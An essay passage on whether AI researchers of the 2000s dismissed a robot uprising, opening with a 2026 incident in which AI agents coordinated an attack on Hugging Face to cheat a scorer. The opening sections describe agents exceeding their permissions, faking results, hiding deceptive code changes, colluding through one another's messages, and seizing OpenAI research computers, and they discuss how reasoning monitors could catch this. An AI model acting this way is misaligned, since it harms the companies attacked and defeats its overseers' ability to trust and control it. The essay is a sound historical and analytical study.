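Early reports made the agents seem more innocent than they were. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well have been right about that, but METR found in August that agents had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

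OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a divided group of agents. One set flooded a shared channel, blocked another set's work and ignored its requests to pause. Some agents called the activity unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Another agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation and carried on. Singer had hoped that machines with some ethics would be safer. Scruples did stop some agents in this incident, but a single message was enough to overcome them in this one.

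### How well the loyal machines did

The attack is a real case to compare with the example of the 100 robots. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The agents also had a trigger in common. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

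METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Such agreement would be very surprising if each agent had decided independently, but it is much less surprising among copies of one model with the same problem. The agents were also reading each other's messages, so persuasion must account for some of the agreement, but the records do not show how much.

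The agents may also have cooperated better because they were copies. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, and suggested that similar models working on similar tasks already had much of the context. The machines most likely to share a fault may therefore also find it easiest to work together, which is a difficulty for Medvedev and Aldasheva that the arithmetic doesn't account for.

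But copies do not always behave alike. Tens of thousands of agents were running, and only about 1,200 used the board. Some of the agents that refused to join the attack were probably copies of the same model as the attackers.

Some evidence also supports using machines against machines. OpenAI has a monitoring system that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if it had been watching these tests. That is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company had improved the system with the incident in mind, so the next attack might be harder to spot.

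METR's investigators had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. They did not catch it lying but said they could not rule this out, so it might have had the same fault as the agents they were investigating.

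### Comparing the attack with an uprising

The July attack had more elements of an uprising than any of the three reported robot rebellions of the 2000s. The agents certainly coordinated. They divided up the work, followed organisers and sometimes gave up their own chances of success for the group.

It is harder to decide whether the agents had an aim of their own. OpenAI had asked them to pass a test, and most of what they did was try to pass it by cheating. But nobody had asked them to work together to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI says some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. These agents had taken on goals from one another, which goes further than refusing to abandon an assigned job.

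The aim also conflicted with what OpenAI wanted, as a pupil's cheating conflicts with what a teacher wants. The agents showed no aim opposed to people as such. They were looking for information about a scorer and happened to look on Hugging Face. In at least 96 of the records, an agent faked results by appearing to run one command while running another. The faked results METR found were small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the report that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

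The agents had no robot bodies, and they depended on people as much as the Global Hawk did. They ran on OpenAI's computers, with an allowance OpenAI had set. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why. The attack quickly lost momentum, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. One of these concluded that the server was probably overloaded and decided to wait for the service to recover.

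Other agents kept going elsewhere, and OpenAI reports that between 13 and 19 July they broke into its internal network and gained full control of a group of research computers. This is closer to an uprising in one respect, because the agents attacked the company that had made them. OpenAI then began shutting down the test runs, and the shutdown worked. If the agents had used their control of those computers to keep themselves running, they would have met a condition on Singer's list that no machine had come close to meeting in 2009.

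## How widely the scepticism was held, and why

AI and robotics researchers of the 2000s have a reputation for dismissing the idea of a robot uprising. The reputation is probably accurate, but nobody seems to have asked a representative group of them whether machines would revolt. The surviving evidence consists of individual statements, some replies to a famous essay, a few informal polls and the findings of one expert panel.

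Most of the people who collected these opinions asked about something other than an uprising. Some asked when machines would match human intelligence. Others asked about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design more intelligent computers that design better ones still, or about the singularity, the upheaval that would supposedly follow. The answers are therefore weak evidence of whether experts expected machines to revolt. Kurzweil expected human-level machines and a singularity, but no war. Someone who thought human-level machines were centuries away could still worry about simpler ones, because Omohundro's chess robot only has to predict that a person will unplug it to have a reason to resist.

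### Individual statements

Brooks, Pollack, Pinker and Winfield all rejected the idea of a robot uprising in their own words, and their statements are the most direct evidence of scepticism. But a list of quotations can easily mislead, because reporters tend to approach people who already have a strong view. According to The Kurzweil Library's *The AI Chasers* (2008), *The Futurist* magazine asked five people who worked on AI in February 2008 how worried everyone should be about killer robots. The five included Brooks and Omohundro, who disagreed sharply.

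Some journalists also asked when robots would revolt rather than whether they would. Popular Science's *Could Robots Take Over the World?* (2004), written around the film *I, Robot*, described such a scenario as "still years away". It compared the film's rebellious robots to Deep Blue, because both followed logical rules, and the hero's robot ally, Sonny, to MIT robots that learned from experience. The comparison has aged badly, since the AI models that have resisted shutdown learned their behaviour.

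Some AI researchers were worried. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, admitted that on some days the technologies he worked with "scare the daylights out of me". In *What about the Singularity?*, he imagined his laboratory completing a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaving it running while everyone went out to celebrate. He estimated that electronics is 1 million to 100 million times as fast as the brain. By the time everyone came back at nine on Monday morning, 69 hours later, the machine would have had the equivalent of 7,900 to 790,000 years to think.

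This assumes that a human-level program would run as fast as its circuits allow, but the first one might well think more slowly than a person. Still, Kuipers clearly took the loss of control seriously. Nobody counted how many of his colleagues did too.

### The replies to Bill Joy

Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, prompted many scientists and engineers to state a view. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species. He considered these technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons because small groups could use them and their products could copy themselves. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

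Revolt was only a small part of Joy's essay. Joy quoted Moravec's remark that species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor. But he also quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician who had killed three people with bombs. In that passage, people let machines make more and more decisions until they can no longer switch them off. Kaczynski wrote that the machines would not have to seize power. A scientist could therefore disagree with much of the essay without saying anything about an uprising.

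Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership of supercomputing centres in the United States, did mention hostile machines, but he did not believe that technologists were "inevitably" creating "a race of antagonistic and intelligent robots" (Karin, 2000). This is a mild denial, since something can be possible without being inevitable. Karin also called the discussion Joy had started invaluable, and asked why Joy had named only certain technologies when ordinary computing had already created serious problems such as the loss of privacy.

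Other critics attacked Joy's timetable. Michael Dertouzos, head of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected that faster chips would not necessarily make machines more intelligent, let alone able to reproduce (Foresight Institute, *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*). He also thought it absurd to ask people to judge future inventions when they could not agree whether the car had been good for society. In a letter printed in *Wired* in July 2000 (*Letters to the Editor*), Davies pointed out that much advanced AI research did not even use the full power of existing computers, and concluded that the bottleneck was researchers' understanding of intelligence.

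This objection was sensible in 2000, but later events weakened it. The Cornell AI researcher Bart Selman explains in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the central ideas behind deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Faster chips were therefore a large part of what was missing, though not enough on their own.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that Joy had left out society. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed that new technologies posed a profound challenge, especially if the technologies could copy themselves. But they thought that the "tunnel vision" of most technological prophecy made one future look unavoidable. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they gave the example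 of nuclear power in the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a small reactor in every home and pessimists predicted an apocalypse.

Neither happened, so the example is a good reason to distrust both kinds of prediction. It doesn't show that the danger the pessimists described was imaginary, because thousands of nuclear weapons existed and still do.

Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, and thought they did so because change frightened them. Fear of change might explain why someone believes a false prediction, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular prediction is false.

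All these people chose to reply, so their number is weak evidence of what scientists in general thought. Readers who agreed with Joy, or who had no opinion, had less reason to write. Most of the critics were also more interested in his predicted dates and his call to abandon research than in whether robots would turn on people.

### The Dartmouth poll

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a three-day conference marking the 50th anniversary of the summer project that gave artificial intelligence its name. Participants answered an informal poll that included a question about when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) reports that 41 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent answered "never".

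These numbers are weaker evidence of scepticism than they look, because nobody knows how many people took part. According to AI Impacts, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser warned that many participants were probably students, since the US military's research agency had paid for several dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to attend. Muehlhauser also thought that some people might have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Someone could believe that a computer would never be conscious and still expect it to plan better than a general.

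Even if everyone understood the poll in the same way, it would be a poor substitute for asking about revolt. A machine could rebel without every aspect of human intelligence, and it would not be hostile just because it had them all.

Five veterans of the 1956 project also gave talks, and four of them made predictions. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not certain. Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then. Ray Solomonoff thought really intelligent machines were not far off and that the danger was political, because computing gave individuals and governments power they could misuse. Only Trenchard More discussed who would be in charge. He hoped people would always dominate machines and thought machines very unlikely ever to match human imagination.

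### IEEE Spectrum's singularity issue

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large international society of engineers, devoted an issue to the singularity. In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette wrote that the magazine had invited people whose achievements and writings had impressed it and who, with a few exceptions, had not publicly embraced or rejected the idea. That was a reasonable way to avoid filling the issue with partisans, though Zorpette himself was openly hostile. He wrote that "the emperor isn't wearing anything" in an attack on Kurzweil's promise that some people then alive would live indefinitely.

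The issue also contained short answers from ten "tech luminaries" on whether the singularity would happen. A blogger's summary, *The Singularity* (2008), counted only three who expected it within 70 years: John Casti, who built computer simulations of complex human systems; Eric Hahn, a software entrepreneur; and Jim Fruchterman, who ran a technology charity. Few of the ten worked on AI. The doubters included Pinker and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who called himself a sceptic and said he didn't know why he felt that way.

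The answers, reprinted in shortened form as IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), show that opinions on the singularity are a poor proxy for opinions on a robot revolt. Jeff Hawkins, who ran a company developing computer memory modelled on the brain, said that a runaway growth of intelligence would never happen, because exponential growth uses up exponentially more resources. Yet he accepted the first premise of Warwick's argument, since he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly.

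Those who believed in the singularity were not predicting a revolt either. Casti thought it would end human supremacy, but he expected people and machines to go their separate ways. Hahn said he was not worried about *The Matrix*, and Fruchterman predicted only a major change in the pace of technology. In the same issue, Brooks directly addressed the idea of a takeover and rejected it with his usual argument about merging with machines.

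The magazine also printed a chart that sorted well-known thinkers by their views. In a comment posted under his name on an online forum, Bostrom complained that the chart listed him as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years. In the same chart, the magazine correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2033. The magazine misclassified him despite having his estimate, so looser labels such as "sceptic" and "alarmist" are not very reliable either.

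### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, came closest to a collective answer. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI in 2008 and chaired it with Selman. Horvitz told *The New York Times* that the association would eventually have had to make some sort of statement, because people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal.

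AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. Among them were Sebastian Thrun, who led the team whose driverless car won the 2005 desert race, Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone, who worked on teams of football-playing robots, and Andrew Ng, a specialist in machine learning. Warwick, de Garis, Joy and Kurzweil were not on the panel, and neither were Brooks and Pollack. The association wanted thoughtful, leading researchers, so the panel was not meant to be a representative sample.

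The association asked the panel to consider whether computers might match or surpass human abilities, and how that could affect society. It also asked the panel to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines, covering "the myths and potential realities". The members talked by email and telephone for several months. Nineteen of them then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

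In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of moving genes between organisms. The AAAI panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, liked the association with scientists taking responsibility for their work, but stressed in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the two situations were otherwise different. The biologists had faced rapid, recent advances and met during a moratorium on their research, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

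David McAllester chaired the one of the panel's three groups that dealt with control. The members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

This is better evidence than the Dartmouth poll or the IEEE answers, because a large robot uprising would be one kind of large-scale loss of control. Anyone who thinks that unlikely must think an uprising at least as unlikely. Answers about when computers will simulate human intelligence don't support the same inference.

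But Horvitz and Selman didn't say how many members agreed. They recommended explaining the scientists' reasons, but gave none themselves apart from the remarks on slow progress. Readers can't tell whether the members thought, like Brooks, that people would correct bad machines, or, like Pinker, that machines would have no motive, or whether they just found the films silly. The chairs called their report interim, but AAAI's page about the study still has only that report and a set of slides.

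The panel nevertheless recommended research on the problem. Members agreed that it would be valuable to find better ways to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that they had reviewed methods resembling modern, more formal versions of Asimov's laws. He thought researchers could build on these with automated logical proof, the mathematics of decisions, and program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification. Some members also wanted to define an intelligence explosion properly and classify the forms it might take, so that researchers could estimate how likely and how risky each form was.

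People can consistently call an outcome unlikely and want to study it, just as they insure houses they don't expect to burn down. "The experts dismissed it" is therefore too simple a description of the panel.

AAAI lists the second group's subject as potentially disruptive advances and their timing, but the chairs describe it in their report as a group on shorter-term challenges. Its members wanted AI that protected privacy, explained its reasoning and handed control smoothly back to people. They also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that studied its victims for a long time and then acted in secret. In 2009 the chairs knew of no such case. The third group discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes unforeseen damage, and what might happen when machines seem to care about people but feel nothing.

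Six members presented the panel's discussions in a one-hour public session in July 2009, according to IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009). Seventeen years later, the attack on Hugging Face was the kind of unexpected outcome that the recommended research was meant to prevent. It is debatable whether it was also the large-scale loss of control that the panel doubted, since it involved hundreds of agents but people regained control within days.

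### The dangers that sceptics put first

Many researchers who dismissed the idea of a robot uprising were worried about robots for other reasons. Noel Sharkey, who had made light of Gaak's escape in 2002, published a warning in *Science* in December 2008. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* reported that there were about 5.5 million service robots in the world and that their number might double by 2011. Sharkey was worried about robots being used to look after children and old people, and to kill.

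Companies in Japan and South Korea had developed robots that could talk to children, quiz them, recognise their faces and raise an alert if a child wearing a radio tag wandered off. Because such a robot would keep a child physically safe, Sharkey feared that parents might leave the child alone with it for many hours a day, or even several days. Nobody knew how this would affect a child, and testing it would be unethical. The closest evidence came from young monkeys that could form attachments only to lifeless substitutes for a mother, and that grew up with severe social problems. A talking robot differs from a lifeless doll, so this evidence doesn't establish what would happen to children, but it is a good reason not to leave them with robots for that long.

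There were already machines to feed old people, wash them and remind them to take their medicine. Sharkey accepted that these could help people stay in their own homes, but he was afraid that relatives and care services would then stop visiting. He thought that Paro, a robot seal that responded like a pet, might relieve the family's guilt more than its owner's loneliness.

In 2008 a person still decided when an armed robot or drone would fire. But the US armed forces wanted one soldier to direct many robots, and since a soldier can't steer several at once, the robots would have to do more by themselves. Sharkey's military argument, which Shay also made two years later, was that no computer could distinguish fighters from civilians at close quarters. A program would need a clear definition of a civilian, but the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines one only as a person who is not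 a combatant. Even with a better definition, the sensors of the time were not good enough.

In each of these cases the robot does roughly what its makers intended, and the harm comes from people relying on it too much or in the wrong place. None of them requires a robot with aims of its own. The military case still overlaps with Warwick's argument, because he also expected armies to take people out of decisions about killing.

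Roboticists had begun holding workshops on such problems a few years earlier, under the name "roboethics". *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, a Georgia Tech essay written by a roboticist around 2007, describes them. The participants included representatives of the Vatican and of Pugwash, which scientists had founded to reduce the danger of nuclear war. A European network of robotics researchers also published a "roadmap" of the ethical questions. The essay begins with Joy's warning and Moravec's forecast that robots would replace humanity, then turns to subjects closer to its author's work. He was studying for the US Army whether a robot could "pull the trigger on its own" and whether robot soldiers might obey the laws of war better than people do. He had also worked with Sony on entertainment robots for nearly a decade, and wondered whether machines that play on people's emotions would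 leave the old with less human company.

He also asked what would happen if robots made labour almost free. One possibility he raised was a society whose people could no longer function without robots. This is close to the future Warwick feared, but in the essay he treated it as a problem of employment and social policy.

Putting the nearer dangers first made sense if attention was limited, because armed drones were already killing people. But a researcher could set that priority without having examined whether machines might eventually revolt. The large literature on nearer dangers is therefore weak evidence that the people who wrote it had considered the idea and rejected it.

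### Reasons that are not arguments

Some scepticism may have come from professional or commercial pressure. Such pressure could make the scepticism look more widespread or more carefully considered than it was, though it would not make the sceptics wrong. There is some evidence of this pressure, but less than one might expect.

The best evidence that researchers feared for their reputations comes from 2014. Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse* reports that four prominent robotics experts declined a journalist's request for an interview about a robot takeover. A fifth, who spoke anonymously, said that people in the field feared that discussing such topics in public could hurt their credibility. The expert also said the subject had already been explained well enough. This is one unnamed person's account of colleagues' fears, and the article doesn't say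 why the other four declined. Researchers plausibly felt the same way ten years earlier, but that is a guess.

Roboticists who kept quiet could have held either opinion. Some may have done so because they privately worried about a takeover, others because they thought the idea ridiculous and didn't want to appear beside a picture of the Terminator. The people who did talk to Business Insider included a writer of books on the future, the editor of a business publication about robots and the head of an industry group. Several of them also did not expect a war with machines.

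Association with science fiction affected how researchers heard the warnings. Selman recalled that the AAAI panel saw no great urgency, and that the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. He was a chair of the panel, so his recollection is unusually good evidence of its mood. It also shows that members judged the warnings partly by who was making them, which is a reasonable shortcut when outsiders are usually wrong but unreliable when a field is about to change.

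Some people took these ideas seriously. Zorpette complained in *IEEE Spectrum* that the science press kept publishing respectful articles about the singularity because some of its advocates had impressive achievements in other fields. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, found similar beliefs in *Rolling Stone* and in official US government reports. Warwick knew that bold forecasts brought publicity.

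Fear of a robot uprising could also sell books. At the South by Southwest festival in 2012, a panel of three "robot experts" discussed whether machines would take over the Earth, and the Los Angeles Times' *Be afraid* noted that two of them wrote novels about wars between people and machines. One, William Hertling, said that if he saw a robotic cat walking down the street, he would take his children and head for the hills, because human-level AI would be about ten years away. The other, Daniel Wilson, had a doctorate in robotics and had written a comic manual called *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*. His case shows why people's opinions should not be inferred from their income. He had as much to gain from the fear as anybody, but he did not believe in a runaway singularity and thought that gradual progress would leave time to deal with problems.

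Sceptics also had interests at stake. Brooks's company sold robots, and many laboratories depended on military funding. Horvitz's concern is the most clearly documented. He asked how anxiety about losing control of machines, which some people considered premature or mistaken, might slow or stop research that could benefit humanity. He also thought that delays in using helpful AI in places such as hospitals would probably continue to do more harm than the dangers some people had raised. These views were a reason to calm the public, which the AAAI panel did recommend.

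Horvitz still wanted the subject studied. The 2014 document announced a programme at Stanford University that would study the effects of AI for a hundred years, with a new report every five. He included the loss of control among the programme's topics, and asked what paths might lead to a dangerous superintelligence and what research could make one less likely.

The idea that researchers kept quiet to protect their grants is still conjecture. The anonymous roboticist talked about credibility and did not mention money. In his essay, the Georgia Tech researcher publicly raised the problem of robots that kill while the Army and Navy were paying for his research. Their money may have encouraged him to ask how robot soldiers could behave well instead of whether anyone should build them, but nothing in the essay shows that it did.

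### How opinion moved after 2009

About five years after the Asilomar meeting, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that relied on something else to supply a description of the world. In his view, even the car that won the 2005 desert race had driven around "blind". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to those older methods.

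Like Brooks, he noted that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning, and he added that many researchers had given up on neural networks before it came. This weakens the main reason the panel gave for its comfort in 2009. Progress had been slow until then, but that turned out to be a poor guide to the next five years.

Selman found no agreement on what to do. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred to build in safeguards, including separate AI programs that monitor a running system. OpenAI's monitoring system is a safeguard of this kind.

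Later surveys were much larger than anything from the 2000s. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 per cent or more.

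Researchers who answer like this are not dismissing the danger, although most still think disaster unlikely. Nobody asked a comparable group the same question in the 2000s, so the exact shift in opinion is unknown. The survey also had no question about revolt, so a researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a disease could have given the same answer as one who feared an army of machines.
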